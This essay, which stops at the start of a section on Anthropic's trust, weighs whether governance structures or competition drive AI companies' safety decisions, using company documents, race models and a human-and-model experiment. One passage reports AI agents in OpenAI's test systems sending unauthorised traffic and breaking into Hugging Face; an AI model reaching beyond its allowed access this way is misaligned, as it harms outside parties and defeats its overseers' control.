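# Internal Governance and Competitive Incentives in AI Companies: Which Sets Their Behaviour?

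## Who decides inside an AI company, and the question in dispute

A handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, capital, researchers and computing power. Some have also adopted rules and created offices that can hold back a dangerous model even when selling it would be profitable. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a safety committee of the controlling non-profit can halt a release. Observers disagree about whether such arrangements reliably make the companies behave more safely, or whether competition and revenue determine what the companies do and the companies adapt the arrangements to suit.

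The answer affects where reformers should put their effort. If internal arrangements work, the choice of chief executives, directors and trustees is one of the public's main protections. If incentives decide how companies behave, reformers should focus on what changes those incentives, such as liability for harm, laws that bind every rival at once, and the terms that investors and large buyers set. Few writers hold either view without qualification. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues for stronger internal safety teams but still thinks some outside regulation is necessary.

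The question became more urgent on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic went public. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at the company gets to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with its stated mission.

### The terms

Internal governance means the rules, offices and powers that determine who in a company may approve, delay or stop its work. Its most visible written part is usually a safety framework, the company's published rules on what safeguards different model capabilities require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

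Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This duty leaves directors free to favour either one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

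Leadership discipline is executives' readiness to enforce the company's safety rules on its own teams, including the teams they most need to keep. Written rules do nothing until someone enforces them, so the term is kept separate from the safety framework itself. A company can have an elaborate framework but very little leadership discipline.

A faction is a group inside a company with enough leverage, through skill, equity, information or control of computing power, to influence the company's course against its stated rules. The word has negative connotations that this definition doesn't justify. Engineers who threaten to leave unless a model ships and safety researchers who threaten to leave if it does are both using the same kind of leverage. "Harmful" is a judgement on what a faction does with its leverage, and people who disagree about the right pace of AI development will apply the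 word to different groups.

Competitive incentives, finally, are the gains from moving first and the losses from falling behind, in revenue, funding, staff and influence.

### From training run to release

OpenAI's preparation of Astra, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems, shows where internal governance and competitive incentives can each influence a company's decisions. *Path to Astra* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of that preparation.

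Research and engineering teams make the first decisions. They choose the data, the practice tasks and the tests, and they start the training runs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor, can make it inevitable. Engineers are also the most likely to see trouble early, though seeing it may not be enough. In May 2026 some engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in the company's training and testing systems, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light the same month. OpenAI then paused part of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened its systems.

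The next stage is use inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. At this stage the system already does work such as writing code or running experiments, often with fewer safeguards than customers would encounter. Some companies give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request. Customers, journalists and rivals see none of this. California and New York have passed laws that cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either for independently verifying what a company reports. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies will reduce outside release to keep an advantage to themselves, which may lengthen this stage. While a model is used only internally, employees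 and directors are almost the only people who can stop its use.

Safety staff then judge the model against the framework. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that label, which calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release.

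*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of who acts on such a finding. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decision. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker, although the SSC may halt a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds.

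The board needs good information to use that power well. When Caputo examined the arrangement in 2024, the board was supposed to check the chief executive but relied on an advisory group to learn of dangers. The chief executive appointed the group's members, and the framework did not protect them from removal.

Anthropic's chain of authority is harder to trace. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate that the decision to release a dangerous model go to the board.

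Outside investors have influence at every stage, mostly indirectly. They set the price of capital, but their votes may count for little. At Anthropic, for example, the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School object to such arrangements because investors supply the capital while unelected directors can override their interests for the sake of a mission. A mission guardian is a person or body with that power. Investors can still pay less for the shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might do so because of Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

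Cloud suppliers control the computing power that AI companies need to train models, and long contracts with them commit the companies to bills they can pay only from revenue or new capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Customers can refuse a product or press for different terms, and the largest may press hard. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, was still unresolved in June 2026.

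OpenAI eventually released Astra with restrictions, giving its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first to a small group of testers. Throughout its account, OpenAI writes that "we" paused, restarted and believe the safeguards suffice, without naming the person or committee that decided. Readers therefore can't tell from the account whether the SSC shaped the outcome or only observed it.

### Four claims that evidence could test

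The governance claim, in testable form, is that among companies under similar commercial pressure, those whose boards and safety staff hold real powers take the safer course more often, and that when such a body overrules a chief executive, the decision stands. Caputo thinks, more conditionally, that internal safety teams can work if they have protected posts, money that doesn't depend on the company's growth and a direct line to the board, much as the United States Federal Reserve is protected from the president. It would count against the governance claim if these bodies never used their powers, or lost them on first use. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". That is a little too strict as a test of influence, since executives who expect a veto may never propose the risky plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how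 many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

If the incentives claim is right, companies facing the same pressures will end up behaving alike whatever their charters, and will abandon their rules once obeying them becomes expensive. Austin (2026) argues this in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, and adds that political incentives now favour speed too. The scholarly version is called "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagine a bidder who offers to buy a listed company and raise its profits by dropping its scruples. Each small shareholder knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so each accepts the offer. The board expects this and drops the scruples first. A company that kept bearing losses its rivals avoided, with no later reward, would be evidence against the incentives claim.

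The takeover mechanism fits AI companies badly. OpenAI has never had widely dispersed shareholders, and at Anthropic the founders' votes and the trust's board seats would stop a hostile bidder even now that the public can buy shares. If market pressure influences these companies, it must do so by some means other than the threat of takeover.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, leads to an intermediate position, the equity claim. On this view, incentives work through staff and suppliers who own a piece of future profits, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders. An ordinary shareholder can complain or sell, but scarce researchers can leave, and a cloud company can withhold computing power or hire the researchers itself. Either move could wreck the firm. The sums are large enough to matter to these superstakeholders. A sale of OpenAI staff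 shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from staff and Microsoft. The chapter interprets this crisis as an example of the mechanism, but only as something "one can imagine", and loyalty to Altman or fear for the company's survival would have moved staff in the same direction.

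If the equity claim is right, limits on shareholders restrict the wrong people, and staff with large unsold holdings would press harder for growth than colleagues without them. Anthropic's special employee shares carry a vote only on limited matters, and its shares for strategic partners generally carry none. Neither restriction limits employees' power to leave.

The other intermediate position is that governance works only while the market permits it. The rules do constrain a company, but only until following them puts it at too great a disadvantage, which depends on what its rivals do. A company should therefore keep strict rules while it leads or while others match them, and loosen them when it falls behind. Anthropic has come close to stating this as policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once included a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. In February 2026 the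 company dropped the commitment, arguing that slowing down alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Under the new version, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic adopts stronger future safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It did keep the safeguards already in place, which a pure incentives account would not obviously predict. Periods of weaker competition distinguish this position from the incentives claim, because if governance structures affect behaviour at all then, incentives are not the full explanation.

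### Why costly decisions are the best test

Much of what AI companies do for safety is also good for business. Business customers want a chatbot that refuses to write malware, and preventing the theft of a model protects the company's main asset. Such conduct does not help decide between the claims, because all of them predict it.

A company's decision is evidence in this dispute only if it is more likely under one claim than the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a well-governed company would adopt some safeguard nine times in ten, and a company driven by competitive incentives would do so just as often because customers like it. Seeing the safeguard multiplies the odds in favour of the governance claim by 0.9/0.9, or one, so the observer learns nothing about which claim is right. Now suppose the safer course would lose the company money, time or position. The well-governed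 company might still choose it with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.2. Seeing the safer choice multiplies the odds by 3.5, and seeing the company press ahead multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or a little under 0.4.

Real cases are harder to judge, partly because outsiders can't easily see what a company gave up. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays", and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said its September pause had set it back against competitors. Both statements may well be true, but a company also gains from a reputation for sacrifice, and nobody outside can check the loss without its schedules and accounts. A pause that follows a public accident is weaker evidence still, since pressing on might bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. If a purely commercial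 company would have paused after such an accident with probability 0.6, the factor of 3.5 shrinks to about 1.2.

It also matters who decides to pause. Anthropic (2023) has kept a public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version, and an April 2026 entry clarifies that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. A pause of that kind reflects well on the executives who ordered it, but leaves open whether the board or the trust could have forced one on executives who didn't want it.

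A company can sometimes avoid a hard decision without leaving a record of it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A company in that position can interpret its measurements leniently, and the record will show only that the model stayed below the threshold. The risk is greatest where the measurement involves judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective assessment than it would like.

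Secrecy limits any answer to this question. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of the companies that "they're not required to make very much public", and according to the Harvard chapter, outsiders may never fully understand what happened at OpenAI in 2023. The small number of companies is an equally serious problem. Perhaps half a dozen lead the field, and each has its own founders, investors, customers and legal form, so a difference in conduct between any two has too many possible causes. If Anthropic proves more cautious than a rival, the reason may be the trust, the founders' convictions or the kind of customer it sells to.

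Most of the facts come from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. Anthropic wrote the rule, found the breach, assessed its seriousness and changed the rule. The change may be sensible, but a company that relaxed its rules whenever they became inconvenient would do the same.

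## Models and experiments on racing and safety

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and work out what a company would do if it calculated its best option. Nobody can do this with real companies, for example by rerunning the 2023 crisis at OpenAI with a different board or giving Anthropic OpenAI's investors. In an experiment, real people make the choices. Much of this work concerns the race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. Researchers can't use the models to establish that such a race is under way, because the models' builders assume the payoffs that would produce one. The models are better suited to working out how much one company's rules could achieve if there were a race.

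### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work refers back to. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

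A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everybody gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity can stand for the commercial loss from coming second.

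Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by some amount, the lead. The leader picks safety *s*. The rival can make up the gap only by skimping, so to win it has to choose a safety level below *s* − lead. Winning that way gives it a payoff of just under *s* − lead, and staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − lead, which rearranges to *s* ≤ lead/*e*.

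The leader's own payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the rival. It therefore chooses

*s* = min(1, lead/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. A team with a comfortable lead can take precautions and still win, but when the teams are nearly level, the leader takes almost none.

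The formula gives the safest Nash equilibrium, meaning the safest outcome in which neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone. There are other equilibria, which the paper doesn't mention. If the rival has already cut its precautions very low, the leader may be stuck at any safety level between the lead itself and lead/*e*, because adding precautions would lose it the race (a tie counts as a win for the leader).

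### What one company's rule can do

To see the effect of one team adopting a strict rule, suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. With no rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader's payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. The figures are the author's own calculations from the model.

Now suppose the leader's board holds the company to a safety level of 0.8. The rival can win with any safety level below 0.6. It will choose one just under 0.6, which gives it a payoff of just under 0.6, compared with 0.4 if it stays behind. The rule therefore lowers the probability of disaster from 60 per cent to about 40 per cent, even though the company that adopted it loses. But the leader's payoff also falls, from 0.4 to about 0.3, so the leader would prefer not to have the rule.

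The temptation is greater than those two numbers suggest. Once the rival has settled at just under 0.6, the leader could win by going slightly below 0.8, and its payoff would jump from 0.3 to nearly 0.8. A chief executive could honestly describe that as a tiny exception. The rival would then cut its own precautions a little, the leader would respond, and the cuts would continue until the leader was back at 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team reduces safety slightly in response to the other.

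A moderately strict rule leads to a worse outcome than no rule. If the board sets 0.5, the rival wins at just under 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to about 70 per cent. With these numbers, a rule that binds only the leader improves overall safety if it requires more than 0.6, and reduces it if it requires between 0.4 and 0.6. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment holds only in part here, because the lead changes hands under both the strict and the moderate rule, but the outcome is more dangerous only under the moderate one.

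A law that required both teams to keep their level of precaution at 0.8 or higher would work far better. The rival could no longer go below that level, so the leader could take complete precautions and still win.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leader held to 0.5 | Rival | just under 0.3 | about 0.15 | about 0.3 |
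| Leader held to 0.8 | Rival | just under 0.6 | about 0.3 | about 0.6 |
| Both held to at least 0.8 | Leader | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Companies could also change the payoffs. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which every company promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The winner then keeps less, so losing is less bad, which reduces effective enmity. If both teams pledge half the prize and regard donating it as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the study's formulas (again with the author's arithmetic) show effective enmity falling from 0.5 to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rising from 0.4 to 0.64. The leader's payoff rises to 0.51 and the rival's to 0.35, so both have a reason to sign. In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins. Their largest concern is its credibility, since a company that had won such a prize might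 be powerful enough to escape its promise.

In this derivation, the leading company's safety level depends on its rival's enmity rather than its own. If the company replaced its chief executive with somebody who didn't mind losing, it would still settle at a safety level of 0.4, because the rival would already have cut its own level to 0.2 and would win at that level if the leading company became more careful. A better chief executive would make the company safer only if it could commit to a safety level before the rival chose, and the rival could see the commitment.

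Whether a company would want to bind itself depends on who decides. If the leader commits in advance to complete precautions, the rival wins at just under 0.8, and the leader gets that figure multiplied by one minus its own enmity. This exceeds 0.4 only if the leader's enmity is below 0.5. Trustees with no financial stake, like Anthropic's, might well be below that threshold, while employees with large unsold shareholdings might be above it. Armstrong and colleagues, and the economists who have modelled the race since, treat each team as a single decision-maker with one level of enmity. Their models therefore can't predict what happens when trustees and engineers in one company want different things, or whether a faction could get the commitment waived.

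### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and how much the teams know, comparing three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With enmity at its highest and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give two teams a disaster probability of zero in the first case, 33 per cent in the second and 42 per cent in the third. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

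Ignorance of where they stand makes teams safer because each cut in safety then improves their chance of winning only slightly. If a team knows a rival is right behind it, it knows that a small cut may decide the race. Extra teams usually raise the risk because they make a close second place more likely. But when teams know only their own capabilities, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

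Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms by a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most mental work. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, probably because a firm that stayed out would still suffer the disaster if a rival caused it.

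That second result counts against the governance claim. A board above the critical size could be well informed and loyal to its shareholders and still vote to race. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include commitment devices, mergers, limits on resources and cautious public entry into the market among the policies that can help in some circumstances. A safety framework would be a commitment device only if the company couldn't easily rewrite it.

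### Slowing down together

Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas real companies choose repeatedly and can watch one another, so one might slow down because it expects the other to follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, at which point both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh call staying level with safety knowledge "pacing".

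In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is. Its two cutoffs depend on α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability; β, the rate at which its rival's progress reduces that profit; and *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either can do better by racing whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at every stage is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

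In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. From a level start on the safety line, their formulas give each firm 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both firms would rather pace together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately. Two identical pairs of firms in identical markets could therefore behave in opposite ways if the firms in only one pair expect restraint from each other.

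This makes more precise the idea that governance works only while the market permits it. It also counts against the strong version of the incentives claim, because in the middle range the incentives allow two outcomes, and which one occurs depends on something else, such as a company's ability to make a believable promise. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses. A public benefit corporation is supposed to count them, so its stated purpose could affect the outcome if its directors acted on it.

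Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only at release, a fixed delay after internal development. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month delay gives the firm a lead of three months' full-speed progress, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. When the danger is moderate, pacing collapses if the delay exceeds a certain length. Companies lengthen this delay if they use their best models internally for longer before releasing them.

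In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information makes things worse. Teams use it before a single, final choice, and learning that a rival is close encourages recklessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, a firm can respond to what it learns, and fear of that response restrains its rival. Companies today are closer to the second case because they release models repeatedly and can change speed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm may gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-level access to its models and records.

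The same two economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion about firms that can't monitor each other perfectly. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Imperfect monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to win

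In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure what drives the race. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stood to gain.

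Gan's central quantity is the hurdle, the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. For a company in a race the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ a measure of how much arriving early improves the odds of winning that prize. With three companies, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle comes to about 8.3 per cent a month. Of that, 0.25 points are ordinary discounting, the preference for earlier profits. Another 0.5 arises because each company takes account of only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest, the hope of taking the prize from the others.

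Under a common rule the hurdle would be only 0.25 per cent, because companies that move together keep the same odds of winning and the whole hazard is counted. In the model, racing companies put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff cuts the research share to 0.06 per cent, lengthens the time to finish to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

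These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 per cent research share. Gan then chose κ to make racing companies pick that share, so the contest's 7.5 points are what remains after accounting for discounting and the shared hazard. The contest's importance also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem has been removed closes 39 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. If the full-speed probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent.

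Below a probability of about 12 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard would push companies past the 50 per cent research share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reasonably argues that a figure for development at full speed should be higher than an unconditional estimate like that, but a reader who still accepts the survey figures will learn little about rivalry from the model. How much of the outcome can be attributed to the contest therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the reader already thinks AI is.

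The calculation for a single careful company is more relevant to internal governance. In this calibration, if one company alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow from 50 per cent to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. With a smaller prize, the rivals might speed up instead. Gan finds that they do so, for small changes around an equal race, when the prize is small relative to the value a company keeps whether or not it wins. The restrained company would gain by speeding up again, so somebody has to hold it to the rule.

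In Gan's model, more safety work at every company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than the same work combined with a common rule on speed. Gan raises the safety share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent at all three companies. They respond by diverting computing power from customers and putting 75 per cent of the total into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, not to slow the race. A safety committee that can demand more testing but can't slow capability research would have the same limitation.

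### People playing the race

The models assume that companies calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose each round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

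*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the game for language models, sets out the payoffs in full. A Safe round earns 1 point if the rival also plays Safe and 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. An Unsafe round earns 2.4 points against Safe and 2.0 against Unsafe. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han assigned each pair one of the three maximums. A player who finishes behind faces no setback.

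With a prize this large, a slight lead is worth a great deal. The author's own calculation uses a nine-round race, the average length, against a rival who always plays Safe. Playing Safe throughout produces a tie and 59 points. Playing Unsafe once wins the race and 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the chance of losing those points is only one in ten, so the expected result is about 99. Playing Unsafe every round would be foolish under that maximum, since the player would keep the winnings only one time in ten, but some Unsafe play raises the expected score in all three conditions.

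Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. A measure of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. After the registered tests showed no significant effect, they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

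The clearest pattern was imitation, which fits the race to the bottom well. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so (*p* = 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the model). The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Among players who had chosen Safe against a Safe opponent in the previous round, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was just significant when the analysis allowed for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply a slight effect in the opposite direction. Since these analyses were exploratory, a repeat with new participants could easily overturn the result on position.

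Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the results with an evolutionary model, in which strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to spread. The model reproduced the broad differences between risk levels, but the best fit required payoffs to have very little influence on which strategies spread, and much of the behaviour looked random.

They recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their data support this only indirectly, because they varied only the risk and kept the competition the same in every condition. Each participant also decided alone and could act at once, without having to persuade a board or risk a colleague resigning over the choice, and none stood to lose anything comparable to a company. The imitation result may therefore describe how an executive is inclined to react to a rival's launch, but it is weak evidence of what an organisation would let that executive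 do.

Pham and colleagues then had seven language models play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent replication. The team first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recite the rules well but lose track of the score or miscalculate the expected payoff. Rewording the game without changing its rules could also change a model's choices. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to risk, to their opponents and to their position in the race, and no common strategy emerged.

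The team also ran races with three, four and five players, and in some runs described the company's executive as believing either that rivals do better through mutual restraint or that they gain only at each other's expense. How a player's rank related to Unsafe play varied with both the model and the description. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, though a simple reading of Armstrong and colleagues suggests it would. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because some of the models tracked the game so badly. The human participants each faced only one rival, so their choices don't test it.

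## What the companies' governing documents allow

AI companies divide the decision to release an AI model among executives, directors, trustees and shareholders, whereas the models of racing treat each company as a single decision-maker. Charters, share classes and committee rules determine who can overrule whom. The companies differ in who appoints the directors, who can stop a release, who can remove the person who stops it, and whether anyone has publicly used these powers.

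| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The LTBT elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive or his designate, and the SSC | The chief executive, and a majority of the board if it takes up the matter |
| Who can remove the person who stops it? | For SSC members, probably the Foundation's own board | The trust for its four directors, the founders for the other three |
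| Has anyone used the power? | Unclear, since OpenAI's account of Astra doesn't name who decided | The trust has elected directors |

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company but controls it through a separate right to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker traces this right to a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. If the directors sided with a reckless chief executive, the Foundation could replace them all.

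OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets the ordinary route to a release, which runs from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive. The SSC is outside this chain because it belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. The memorandum lets it halt a release or require changes to safety procedures. Its veto doesn't depend on the framework's thresholds, so it doesn't have to show that the chief executive misapplied the rules. But the decision is his unless the committee intervenes, so if its members are badly informed, divided or slow, the release goes ahead.

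The SSC meets one of Caputo's conditions for an effective safety team, a direct line to the board. Its finances are less independent, because the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's value. If a delay lowers that value by $1 billion, the Foundation loses about $260 million. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but a director could sincerely believe that a larger endowment does more good than postponing a launch.

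Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they may be asked to review, as guardians of the mission, plans they have already supported as directors of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two appointments reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he has no commercial directorship to compromise him, but he also has no vote on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He can hear what its directors are planning, but if he objects he has to persuade the Foundation to act.

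It is less clear how well the posts are protected. A non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors normally choose their own colleagues and successors. Unless the memorandum protects seats on the SSC, a majority of the Foundation's directors could replace a chair who halted a profitable release. Some of that majority would also be directors of the company that wanted the release.

The attorney general's involvement makes the arrangement more durable than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite alone. Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants and had little control of the business. But officials can agree to changes. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the structure who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the October 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list its shares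 at a reasonable price. A change made for that reason would be a clear case of market pressure overriding governance, but so far it is only one critic's forecast.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

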